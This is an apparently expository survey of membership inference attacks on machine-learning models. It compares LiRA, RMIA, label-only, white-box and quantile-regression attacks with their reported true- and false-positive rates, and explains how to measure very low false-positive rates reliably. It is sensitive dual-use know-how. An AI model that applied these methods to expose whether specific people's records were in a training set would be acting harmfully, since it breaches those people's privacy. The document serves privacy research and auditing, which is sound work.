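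In another test, the targets were publicly available CIFAR-10 classifiers that someone else had trained. Against a ResNet-34, a common image network with 34 layers, the attack found 5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. With shadow models of 18 or 50 layers instead, it found 4%. But the attacker still had the original training code, and each shadow model trained on about five sixths of the target's training images. These experiments also mostly changed one assumption at a time, while a real attacker would probably get several wrong at once.

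An attacker can also avoid imitating the target, and so doesn't need to know its architecture or training recipe. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) describes an attack that trains one small model to predict a threshold for each record. The attacker queries the target with public records, computes a score for each, and trains the small model to predict these scores. For an FPR of 1%, the training penalty for predicting a score that is too low is 99 times the penalty for predicting one that is too high by the same amount. The average penalty is smallest when the model predicts the value that only 1% of non-members like this record would exceed. The attacker flags a record as a member if its score on the target is above that value.

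### Fewer probabilities

The numerically stable version of LiRA needs the probability of every class. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares this full set of probabilities with two less informative outputs. One is the probability of the true class alone. The other is a prediction set, which lists the classes whose probability reaches some threshold but leaves out the probabilities themselves. With a threshold of 0.04, the hospital's model would return "short or medium" for the employee.

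Zhu and colleagues treated the probabilities from IN and OUT models as random draws from Dirichlet distributions, which describe lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. In their standard example, the true class's probability averages 0.6 in IN models, which trained on the record, and 0.5 in OUT models, which did not. With ten classes, the best possible attack was strongest with all the probabilities, weaker with only the true class's probability, and weakest with only the prediction set. This order held both on average over all false-positive rates and at a rate of 0.1%.

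An attacker who has all the probabilities can compute the other two outputs from them, so the full list can never be less useful. It is more useful here because, in this model, training on a record both lowers the total probability of the wrong classes and spreads it less evenly among them. According to the bounds Zhu and colleagues derived, the advantage of the full list grows with the number of classes.

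A prediction set reveals the most about membership when the threshold for including a class is moderate, because a very low threshold includes every class and a very high one includes none. Adding randomness to the choice of classes reduces this leakage.

The attackers in this analysis know both distributions exactly, which no real attacker does. Zhu and colleagues checked that Dirichlet distributions fit the outputs of two real image classifiers, but compared the three kinds of output only on simulated probabilities.

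### Only the predicted class

A developer can return only the predicted class, without confidence scores. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, noted that this easily mitigates attacks that rely on those scores. But an attacker who can send many queries can still estimate the model's confidence by measuring how much a record must be altered before the predicted class changes.

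Suppose the hospital's model predicts a medium stay for the employee. If a slight change to one blood value changes the prediction to a long stay, the record is close to the model's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. If the prediction stays the same after large changes, the record is far from the boundary. The model is usually confident about such records, so this is some evidence of membership.

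Boundary attacks measure how much a record must change before the model's prediction changes. A search algorithm such as HopSkipJump repeatedly queries the model to find the smallest such change, and the attacker labels the record a member if that change is larger than a threshold. Li and Zhang set the threshold from the distances of random inputs, while Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues set it with a shadow model in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020). They also proposed substitutes for the distance that need fewer queries, such as adding random noise to the record many times, or flipping and shifting an image, and counting how often the prediction stays correct.

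Choquette-Choo and colleagues did not generally expect their label-only attacks to beat attacks that see confidences, but they named exceptions, such as models whose developers distort the confidences as a defense. They measured success as accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, and their attacks found nearly 100% of the members. An attack that finds nearly all members but has an accuracy of 80% would wrongly flag about 40% of non-members. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) tested the existing label-only attacks at low false-positive rates in *Chameleon* and found them ineffective. Their own attack does much better, but it requires the attacker to plant data in the target's training set.

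Boundary attacks fail at low false-positive rates for the same reason the LOSS attack does. A typical non-member can lie as far from the boundary as any member, so no single threshold separates the two groups. Two later attacks instead compare each record with itself.

The attack in *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) needs only one query per record. The attacker trains models on data that does not overlap with the target's training data, and uses some of them to find a change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The attacker increases the change in small steps until another of these models, reserved for checking, gives the true class a probability below a chosen limit. The changed image should now fool a model that has not trained on the original. If the target still classifies it correctly, the attacker labels the original a member. A lower limit means a larger change and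 fewer false positives.

On CIFAR-100, at an FPR of 0.1%, this attack found 6.7% of members, while the best earlier label-only attack found 0.3%. The attacker did not need to know the target model's architecture. Tailoring the size of the change to each image was essential. When the attack used one fixed size for every CIFAR-10 image, it found 2.3% of members at an FPR of 1.4%, hardly better than guessing.

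Peng and colleagues tested only 1,000 non-members, however, so an FPR of 0.1% is a single false positive. Their best precision on CIFAR-10, 96.2% at a TPR of 5%, corresponds to flagging 50 members and two non-members. If only 1% of the images tested were members, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of about 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, adapted LiRA's offline version to the predicted class. Their attack, DHAttack, works like this:

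1. The attacker labels 20,000 images with the target's predictions and trains 256 shadow models on them.
2. The attacker turns the image in question into a plain white one in 30 equal steps, and records the step at which each shadow model's prediction changes.
3. The attacker fits a bell curve to these numbers, which describe models that did not train on the image.
4. The attacker does the same on the target model and labels the image a member if its number lies far enough up the curve.

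Measuring the distance to the decision boundary in one fixed direction takes far fewer queries than searching for the nearest point on the boundary. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for three CIFAR-10 models. Random guessing would have a TPR of 0.1%.

| Attack | Queries per record | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100–1,000 | 0.17% | 0.14% | 0.15% |
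| Boundary distance, threshold from random inputs | 700–21,000 | 0.19% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Boundary distance, threshold from a shadow model | 6,500–11,000 | 0.19% | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| DHAttack | 30–50 | 1.56% | 2.58% | 2.93% |

These targets were easy to attack, with test accuracy between 66% and 76% and training accuracy of almost 100%. On two traffic-sign classifiers with a generalization gap of 7 to 8 points, DHAttack identified only 0.68% and 0.16% of members. LiRA, which uses the probabilities, identified 8.4% at the same FPR on CIFAR-10 models with 90% test accuracy. Hiding the probabilities therefore seems to protect most members, but not all.

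DHAttack usually weakened when the attacker's data or model architecture didn't match the target's. When the attacker used ImageNet photographs instead of CIFAR-10 images, the TPR on VGG-16 fell from 1.56% to 0.86%. Shadow models with a different architecture lowered the TPR on MobileNetV2 and ResNet-56, but raised it on VGG-16, from 1.56% to 1.90% with one architecture and 2.19% with the other. Differences of a percentage point or so may be noise, since Li and colleagues report TPRs from 2.2% to 4.0% in different experiments on MobileNetV2 targets with matching shadow models.

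The evidence is weaker for tabular data like the hospital's records. DHAttack found 0.34% of members on the shopping data, compared with 0.21% for the best earlier attack, and it was no better than the earlier attacks on a set of news articles. Li and colleagues suggest that such data has no natural counterpart to the white image.

If queries are the main obstacle, an attacker can copy the target model once and attack the copy. *LoMime* (2026) reports that making the copy takes about as many queries as testing 1% of the training records directly, and that the accuracy of attacks on the copy is within a point of that of attacks on the target. The tests included shopping and hospital data. However, accuracy does not measure how well the attack works at a low FPR.

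### What the weights add

Sablayrolles and colleagues argued that an attacker with access to the model's weights has no advantage over one who sees only the loss, and a gradient experiment by Carlini and colleagues seemed to support this.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, dispute the argument that an optimal attack needs only the loss. That argument assumes that the probability of ending up with a particular model depends only on its training loss, which is true for a special kind of training that adds carefully designed noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Ordinary training takes large, separate steps, and they show that the probability then also depends on the gradients and on how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. An optimal attack would use these too, and computing them requires the model's weights.

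Each training record pulls the weights in the direction that lowers its own loss, and at the end of training these pulls roughly cancel. The attack exploits this balance. Suppose the attacker is testing one record and has all the other training records. If the tested record was a member, the pulls of the others add up to a pull in the opposite direction to its own. Otherwise, they roughly cancel.

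In symbols, let g be the record's gradient after a correction for the curvature of the loss, r the corrected average gradient of the other records, and n the number of training records. Leaving out minor terms, the attack computes:

|g|²/n + 2 r·g

At an exact minimum, r is −g/n if the record was a member and zero if it was not. The expression is therefore −|g|²/n for a member and +|g|²/n for a non-member. On a smaller version of the shopping data, at an FPR of 0.1%, using only the first part of the expression identified 0.09% of members, using only the second identified 0.70%, and using both identified 16.65%.

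Suri and colleagues compared the full attack with LiRA, which used 127 shadow models. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Data | LiRA | Attack with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories, 100 purchase styles | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| MNIST, odd or even digits | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| FashionMNIST, images of clothing | 0.63% | 0.89% |

The attack did much better than LiRA on the shopping data and about as well on the images. All the target models were very small, because the exact correction for curvature needs a matrix with a row and a column for each weight. An approximation that avoids storing this matrix worked almost as well, but Suri and colleagues tested it on the same small models.

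The white-box attacker in this comparison also knows the other training records, while the LiRA attacker does not. To separate this advantage from the benefit of the weights, Suri and colleagues tested Attack-L, a black-box attack by Ye and colleagues that uses the same knowledge of the other records, on 1,000 records from the smaller shopping dataset. The white-box attack had the higher AUC, 0.79 against 0.74. But at an FPR of about 5%, the two attacks found almost the same share of members, 23.0% and 23.4%. Any benefit from the weights may therefore lie at lower false-positive rates. The test had only 500 non-members, too few to measure performance at those rates.

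The white-box attack becomes much weaker if the attacker does not know all the other training records, so Suri and colleagues recommend it only for audits. A developer has the weights and the whole training set, and can use the attack without training shadow models or setting data aside for them. An auditor who uses only black-box attacks may underestimate how much a model leaks.

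## Can a strong attack be run with few shadow models?

Nearly all of LiRA's compute goes into its shadow models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that training 256 of them on CIFAR-10 took about 29 hours, compared with about seven minutes for one target model. Querying them and computing the scores added another 15% to 17%. If a target took a week to train, 256 shadow models would take almost five years on the same hardware.

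Training fewer shadow models weakens the attack, and its performance drops quickly below 64 models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that the online version's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.72 with 254 shadow models, 0.67 with four and 0.64 with two. At an FPR of 0.01%, the TPR fell from 3.4% with 254 models to 0.8% with two. The offline version with a single model had an AUC of 0.53, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Attacks that use fewer models need another source of information to make up for the missing ones.

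### RMIA: comparing a record with random records

LiRA compares a model trained with the record to one trained without it. RMIA, the attack of Zarifzadeh and colleagues, makes the second case more specific by supposing that some other record from the population was in the training set instead. Call the tested record x, the other record z and the target model θ. The attacker wants to know how much more likely training was to produce θ with x than with z. Bayes' rule turns this into quantities that an attacker can estimate:

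LR(x, z) = [Pr(x|θ) / Pr(x)] / [Pr(z|θ) / Pr(z)]

Pr(x|θ) is the target's confidence on x. Pr(x) is the average confidence that similar models give x, when half of them trained on it and half did not. The first bracket therefore measures how much more confident the target is on x than one would expect, and the second does the same for z. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker trains a few shadow models, or uses existing ones.
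2. The attacker divides the target's confidence on x by the baseline Pr(x).
3. The attacker computes the same ratio for thousands of random records that were not in the training set.
4. The score of x is the share of random records for which LR(x, z) is at least γ, a number that Zarifzadeh and colleagues set to 2.
5. If the score is above a threshold, the attacker labels x a member.

An offline attacker has only OUT models and must guess what IN models would do. Zarifzadeh and colleagues assume that the average IN confidence is a × (average OUT confidence) + (1 − a), where a lies between 0 and 1. The baseline is then:

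Pr(x) ≈ ½ [(1 + a) × (average OUT confidence) + (1 − a)]

To choose a, the attacker uses one shadow model to attack another and keeps the value that works best. For CIFAR-10 this was 0.3.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 0.3 and the attacker has one shadow model, which was not trained on any of the records below. The target model gives the same confidence to a patient who is hard to classify and a typical one, so the LOSS attack cannot tell them apart.

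| Record | Target's confidence | Shadow model's confidence | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard patient | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.74 |
| Typical patient | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random record 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random record 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Random record 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Random record 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Random record 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

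With γ = 1, the hard patient beats all five random records and scores 1, while the typical patient beats records 1, 2 and 4 and scores 0.6. With γ = 2, a patient's ratio has to be at least twice a random record's to beat it. The hard patient then beats only records 2 and 4 and scores 0.4, and the typical patient beats none and scores 0.

The adjusted baseline is meant for cases like random record 4, on which the target is 2.5 times as confident as the shadow model. Simple difficulty calibration would give this record a high score, although the target's confidence of 0.25 is unlikely for a member. The adjustment lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 0.60. On CIFAR-10, removing the adjustment (a = 1) lowered RMIA's AUC by up to 5.5%.

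With one target model and one query per record, RMIA's random records cannot improve its ROC curve, although Zarifzadeh and colleagues attribute much of the attack's power to them. A record's score can rise only when its own ratio rises, so ranking records by score gives the same order as ranking them by ratio, apart from ties. The random records are useful for setting the threshold. With γ = 1, the score is the share of non-members with a lower ratio, so flagging scores above 0.999 gives an FPR of about 0.1%.

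Using too few random records weakens the attack, because many target records then get the same score. With 254 shadow models on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.59 with 25 random records, 0.68 with 2,500 and 0.69 with 25,000.

### How much one shadow model achieves

Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-100 models with a test accuracy of 67.5%. All the attacks in this table are offline, and each except Attack-P uses one shadow model.

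| Attack | AUC | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-P (no shadow model) | 0.759 | 0.01% |
| LiRA | 0.690 | 0.54% |
| Attack-R | 0.816 | 0.06% |
| RMIA | 0.872 | 2.06% |

LiRA has a lower AUC here than an attack that trains no models, but it identifies far more members at the low FPR. RMIA is best on both measures. RMIA also performed best on ImageNet, but its TPR there was only 0.06%.

RMIA's AUC is nearly as high with one shadow model as with 127, when it reaches 0.906. The number of models matters much more at low false-positive rates. At a rate of 0.01%, RMIA identified 2.1% of CIFAR-100 members with one model, 7.1% with four and 11.5% with 127.

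RMIA also depends on training the shadow models on data similar to the target's. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models using shadow models trained on CINIC-10. With one shadow model, RMIA had an AUC of 0.65 and LiRA had 0.54, but at an FPR of 0.01% each found only 0.06% of members. With four shadow models, RMIA found 0.22% at that FPR, compared with 2.9% when the shadow models were trained on CIFAR-10.

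The RMIA paper also tested non-members from outside the population the target model was trained on. An employer would face this case when checking whether an employee's record was used to train a model on HIV patients, since the employee may not have HIV. In the test, members were CIFAR-10 images and non-members were CINIC-10 images. With 127 shadow models, RMIA's AUC was at least 21% higher than Attack-R's, and offline LiRA did little better than guessing. When the non-members were random noise, LiRA did much worse than guessing.

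Zarifzadeh and colleagues credit the comparison with random records for this too, but the baseline probably accounts for much of it. They set a to 0 for this test, so the baseline is never below 0.5. If the target's confidence on an unfamiliar image is 0.1, the ratio is then at most 0.2, however low the shadow models' confidence is. As the share of unfamiliar images among the non-members rose, RMIA's AUC improved, but its TPR at an FPR of zero fell, since a few such images still look like members.

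### Predicting the threshold instead

The attack in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* needs no shadow models. It trains one model to predict a threshold for each record. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*.

Bertran and colleagues used the same small pretrained image network as their regression model against every image classifier. Training it took about 16 GPU hours on ImageNet and half an hour on CIFAR, or 128 and four GPU hours including the search for good settings.

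The table gives their results at an FPR of 0.1% against ResNet-50 classifiers. They report precision with equal numbers of members and non-members, and the TPRs in brackets are calculated from that precision and the FPR.

| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LOSS attack | 46.8% (0.09%) | 60.9% (0.16%) |
| LiRA, 2 shadow models | 56.0% (0.13%) | 83.2% (0.5%) |
| LiRA, 8 shadow models | 98.7% (8%) | 93.7% (1.5%) |
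| Quantile regression | 99.6% (28%) | 64.5% (0.18%) |

On ImageNet, the attack finds more than three times as many members as LiRA with eight shadow models, but on CIFAR-10 it hardly improves on using the same threshold for every example.

Bertran and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 has too little data for their regression model to learn good thresholds. They had 25,000 non-members to train it on, while ImageNet offers more than half a million. The model is trained on one score per non-member and has to learn from similar images what range is normal. With a shadow model, the attacker can directly observe how a similar classifier treats the record. In their CIFAR experiments, the thresholds from shadow models fitted the non-members' scores better than the regression model's did. In every image experiment, the attack whose thresholds fitted non-members best was also the strongest. The method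 may therefore be sound, and its weakness on CIFAR-10 may come from having too few records to learn the thresholds well.

This is convenient for the attacker, because shadow models take little compute to train on small datasets. But small tabular datasets did not cause the same problem. On four of them with about 5,000 records each, with decision trees as both target and attack model, quantile regression had a precision of 83% to 88% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 80% to 90% for LiRA with 64 shadow models.

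The ImageNet result may not hold for every target. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the attack on their own ResNet-50, which had a test accuracy of 58.6% instead of 67.5%, and identified only 0.06% of members at an FPR of 0.01%. The stricter FPR explains part of the drop from 28%, but the result probably also depends heavily on the target and on how well the attacker tunes the regression model.

### Reconstructing how the loss fell

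A record's loss at the end of training doesn't show how that loss changed during training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, compared members and non-members whose final losses were similarly tiny. The non-members were mostly easy records, whose loss was low from early on. The model's predictions took longer to settle for members, about 35 passes through the data compared with 26 for non-members. An attacker who could see the loss after every pass could tell many of the members from the non-members.

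A black-box attacker sees only the finished model, so Liu and colleagues recreate a substitute for its history by distillation, which means training a copy to reproduce another model's output probabilities:

1. The attacker trains one shadow model on part of the available data.
2. The attacker queries the target with the rest of the data, trains a copy on its answers, and saves the copy after every pass through the data. The attacker does the same with the shadow model.
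3. For records whose membership in the shadow model's training set is known, the attacker computes the loss on each saved copy of the shadow model and on the shadow model itself.
4. The attacker trains a small neural network to tell members from non-members by these sequences of losses.
5. For the record in question, the attacker computes the same sequence from the target and its copies and gives it to this network.

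The copies are never trained on the target's training set, so any information they contain about it must come from the target's outputs on other inputs. After this preparation, testing each new record takes only a few queries.

On CINIC-10, the attack found 5.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Online LiRA with 256 shadow models found 5.0%, and offline LiRA with 128 found 2.1%. All three queried the target once per record. The best earlier attack with a single shadow model, by Watson and colleagues, found 0.6%.

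The attack needs far more data than the target does. The target trained on 10,000 images, while the attacker used 220,000 for distillation. With 20,000 distillation images, the TPR fell to 1.8%, although the copy classified new images just as accurately. If the target were trained on 10,000 hospital patients, an attacker would need records from 220,000 people to match the better result. The target was also a weak classifier, with a test accuracy of 61%. When Liu and colleagues trained the target on 30,000 images, its generalization gap narrowed from 34 to 21 points, and the attack found 2.8% of members using 150,000 images for distillation.

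Later attacks use the target's outputs to improve the shadow models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes one by Galichin and colleagues, who distil the shadow models from the target. They report better results than LiRA and the loss-trajectory attack on image data, though training is still the most compute-intensive step. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) instead draws many shadow models with shared parts from one network, and adjusts them so that their outputs are more like those of an independently trained model.

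### Combining LiRA and RMIA

RMIA's ratio uses only the average confidence of the shadow models. LiRA also uses the spread, which carries information because confidence varies less among models that trained on a record. Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, published in September, combined LiRA's likelihood ratio with RMIA's random records. Their attack, PL-MIA, works like this:

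1. The attacker computes LiRA's log likelihood ratio for the tested record and for each random record.
2. For each random record z, the attacker subtracts its value from the tested record's and divides by the typical size of such differences between non-members.
3. The attacker converts the result into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the tested record is a non-member.
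4. The attacker transforms each p-value into tan((0.5 − p) × π), where the angle is in radians, and averages the results.

RMIA gives every win over a random record the same weight, whatever the margin. PL-MIA weights stronger wins more heavily by converting a p-value of 0.5 to 0, one of 0.01 to 32 and one of 0.0001 to 3,183, so a few very strong comparisons can decide the result.

The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.01% on CIFAR-100. Half the shadow models trained on each tested record.

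| Shadow models | LiRA | RMIA | PL-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| 32 | 9.9% | 11.5% | 10.3% |
| 64 | 10.7% | 11.8% | 13.2% |
| 254 | 11.6% | 12.7% | 16.8% |

PL-MIA is the strongest attack with many shadow models but useless with four, because it then has to estimate each record's variance from only two values. Pooling the variance over altered versions of the same image raised its TPR with four models only to 0.7%. With 254 models on CIFAR-10, its TPR was 4.45% and RMIA's was 4.35%, a difference smaller than the variation between targets.

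It is unclear why PL-MIA does better. With one query per record, all of its p-values fall as the tested record's own likelihood ratio rises, so the records stay in the order LiRA gives them. Niu and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that counting wins against random records leaves LiRA's power unchanged. Yet when they added this count to online LiRA on CIFAR-10, the TPR at an FPR of zero rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. Replacing the count with the transformed p-values raised it only to 3.4%. Some of the gain may come from other differences between the implementations, such as how they combine the altered versions of each image.

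PL-MIA's more distinctive benefit is a ready-made threshold. If the p-values of non-members were uniform and independent, the average would follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. The threshold for a chosen FPR α is then tan((0.5 − α) × π), or about 318 for an FPR of 0.1%. In practice, the p-values are only roughly uniform, and they are not independent because they all involve the same tested record. Niu and colleagues checked the threshold on three image datasets, and the actual FPR was below the intended one on all three. The attacker would therefore accuse fewer non-members than planned, but also miss some members that a lower threshold would catch.

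### Does RMIA beat LiRA when models are plentiful?

Zarifzadeh and colleagues' large-budget results don't fully support their claim that RMIA "dominates prior work in all test scenarios", whatever the computing budget. They tested large budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, with ten target models per dataset, 254 shadow models and 18 queries per record. At an FPR of 0.01%, online RMIA found 4.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and online LiRA found 3.4%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 11.4% and 10.9%, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of about two points between targets, and LiRA had a slightly higher AUC.

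*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* takes the opposite view for attackers with more than 128 shadow models. It cites a comparison at an FPR of 0.1% from *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024). That paper attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier of the same type that Zarifzadeh and colleagues used, with 256 shadow models each for online LiRA and online RMIA, and 128 for Attack-R. LiRA, which queried each image and its mirror image, performed best.

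Two other comparisons favor LiRA. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tested classifiers adapted from pretrained models, with 16 or 1,024 training examples per class. RMIA was less sensitive to the number of shadow models, but it did not exceed LiRA in either setting, and both attacks levelled off at 64 shadow models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found LiRA stronger than RMIA with enough shadow models, especially at low false-positive rates. Its tests of RMIA included a small language model trained on about 524,000 records.

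Niu and colleagues independently reran the comparison, and RMIA still outperformed LiRA even with 254 models. But they followed the training procedure of Zarifzadeh and colleagues, so their result is weak evidence about other targets.

The choice of γ may explain part of the disagreement. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that it made little difference, but Niu and colleagues found RMIA highly sensitive to it on CIFAR-10, and weaker than LiRA at γ = 1. In the language-model tests with 10,000 random records, the TPR at an FPR of 0.01% dropped to zero once γ reached 1.1, because so few random records passed the test that many members and non-members had the same score. Using 300,000 random records largely fixed this.

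With many shadow models, LiRA beats RMIA in some comparisons but not all, so RMIA does not win at every budget. The comparisons also mostly use different false-positive rates, with 0.1% for the one that favors LiRA on CIFAR-10 and 0.01% or zero for those that favor RMIA. An auditor can run both attacks without deciding which is better, since they can use the same shadow models and, once these exist, the second attack requires little more than extra queries.

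## How can a very low false-positive rate be measured reliably?

At the lowest FPRs in the comparisons of LiRA and RMIA, a result can depend on one or two non-members. Carlini and colleagues tested each CIFAR-10 target on 25,000 images it had not trained on. An attack with an FPR of 0.1% wrongly flags 25 of these images, while an FPR of 0.001% would correspond to 0.25 images, which is less than one false positive.

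Researchers cannot measure an FPR of 0.001% on a single target model with 25,000 non-members, because the lowest nonzero rate is one in 25,000, or 0.004%. In practice, they put the threshold just above the highest-scoring non-member and report the TPR at zero false positives. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, every variant of LiRA had an actual FPR of zero at a nominal rate of 0.001%.

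A TPR measured this way depends on one image, the highest-scoring non-member. If its score is unusually high, the threshold rises and many members fall below it. Across the paper's 256 CIFAR-10 targets, online LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% averaged 10.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. At an FPR of 0.001%, it averaged 4.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, more than a quarter of the average.

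### What zero errors show

Suppose an attack's true FPR is p and a researcher tests it on n independent non-members. The probability of seeing no false positives is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the FPR is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact version to plan small clinical trials. About 31% of patients on one cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients also take a protective drug and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the true rate with the protective drug is below 31%. The approximation 3/n is called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for estimating the risk of side effects that no trial patient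 had.

With 25,000 non-members, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 0.012%, twelve times the 0.001% that the researcher wanted to show. Showing a rate of 0.001% takes about 300,000 non-members with no false positives, or about 470,000 with one.

A test with no false positives among 25,000 non-members is compatible with an FPR of either 0.001% or 0.012%, but these rates can give very different precision. On the earlier list of one million people with 10,000 members, an attack with a TPR of 2.2% had a precision of 96% at an FPR of 0.001%. At an FPR of 0.012%, it would flag about 119 non-members, and its precision would be 65%.

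### Intervals for small counts

When there is at least one false positive, researchers usually calculate a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the false-positive rate. The lower limit is the rate at which the probability of getting at least as many false positives as were observed is 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which the probability of getting that many or fewer is 2.5%.

A test that finds 25 false positives among 25,000 non-members measures an FPR of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.065% to 0.148%. If the true rate were 0.065%, we would expect about 16 false positives, and 25 or more would occur in only one test in 40. If the true rate were 0.148%, we would expect about 37, and 25 or fewer would be equally rare. The table gives the intervals for three tests that all measure an FPR of 0.1%.

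| False positives | Non-members tested | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 25 | 25,000 | 0.065% to 0.148% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% |

The first row matches Peng and colleagues' test of their label-only attack on CIFAR-100. At the attack's TPR of 6.7%, a positive answer might multiply the odds of membership by anywhere from 12 to more than 2,000.

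LiRA's TPR of 8.4% at the same FPR is 2,100 of 25,000 members, with an interval of only 8.1% to 8.8%. Nearly all the uncertainty in the ratio of TPR to FPR comes from the FPR, and the ratio could be anywhere between 57 and 130. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) plots Clopper-Pearson intervals for LiRA's TPR over ten repeats, each with new shadow datasets, but at a low FPR, intervals for the TPR alone leave out the larger source of error.

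Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least as often as their confidence level requires, and usually more often, so they are somewhat wider than necessary. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) points this out and suggests a one-sided interval where only the upper limit matters, or an approximate interval whose coverage is closer to the stated level.

### Where the trials come from

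A researcher can collect more non-member trials by testing more records or by training more target models. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) state in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that, for a reliable measurement, the number of models times the number of records must be much larger than one divided by the FPR.

Measuring the FPR for a single record takes many models, because each model trained without the record provides only one trial. Aerni and colleagues had 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the images, so about 10,000 had not seen any given image. An FPR of 0.1% for one image then means ten errors, with an interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Few researchers can train that many models. To test defenses, Aerni and colleagues instead used 500 chosen records and 64 models, which gives 16,000 non-member trials and 16 errors at an FPR of 0.1%.

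Most studies test every record in the dataset on a few target models. Carlini and colleagues repeated each CIFAR-10 attack ten times, giving 250,000 non-member trials. At that size, an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to two or three errors. With two errors, the confidence interval for the FPR runs from 0.0001% to 0.0029%. If the true FPR were at the upper end, the attack on the list of a million people would have a precision of 88%.

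These intervals assume independent trials, and repeated attacks on one dataset are not independent. Every target is tested on the same 50,000 images, so if the attack wrongly flags an image for one target, it is likely to do so for others. A target's quirks, such as unusually high confidence, also affect the results for all the records tested on it. Using each of 256 models as the target gives over six million non-member trials, but they estimate the false-positive rate less precisely than the same number of independent trials would.

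The spread between target models gives a rough check on how reliable the measurement is. For online LiRA at an FPR of 0.1%, counting error in the number of members found would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, but the observed value was 0.6. The rest comes from differences between models and from thresholds that each depend on a few dozen non-members.

### Choosing the threshold on the same data

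LiRA's usual evaluation sets the threshold on the target model's own scores, so it does not test whether that threshold would give the same false-positive rate on new data. A threshold that wrongly flags 25 of 25,000 non-members as members may flag more or fewer of the next 25,000. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, thresholds varied much more from model to model at an FPR of 0.001% than at 0.1%.

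The problem is worse when a researcher tries many thresholds and reports the best result. Privacy auditors often do this when they use an attack's error rates to estimate a lower bound on how much a training method leaks. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) recalculated the results of earlier audits. Without a correction, the estimates exceeded the proven maximum leakage up to four times more often than the stated confidence level allows. Valid methods gave estimates 5% to 93% lower. An uncorrected audit can therefore wrongly indicate that a training method leaks more than its proven maximum. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest that nobody noticed because most audits use attacks too weak to come near that maximum.

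The auditor can use either of two standard remedies. One is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and count errors on the rest, which needs no further assumptions but leaves fewer trials for counting errors. The other is to widen the confidence intervals to allow for the number of thresholds tried. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) combines the two, using calibration runs to fix a list of K thresholds and separate runs to count errors. Each threshold has two error rates, so each interval gets 1/(2K) of the permitted error probability. With ten thresholds and 95% confidence overall, each interval has to hold with 99.75% confidence. If there are zero errors in n trials, the auditor can then conclude only that the FPR is below about 6/n, compared with 3/n for a single bound at 95% confidence, so the same bound takes twice as many trials.

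### What a pooled rate measures

Pooling means putting the scores of many records into one list and applying a single threshold. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the pooled FPR and TPR are the averages of the individual records' FPRs and TPRs at that threshold. The individual rates can be very different.

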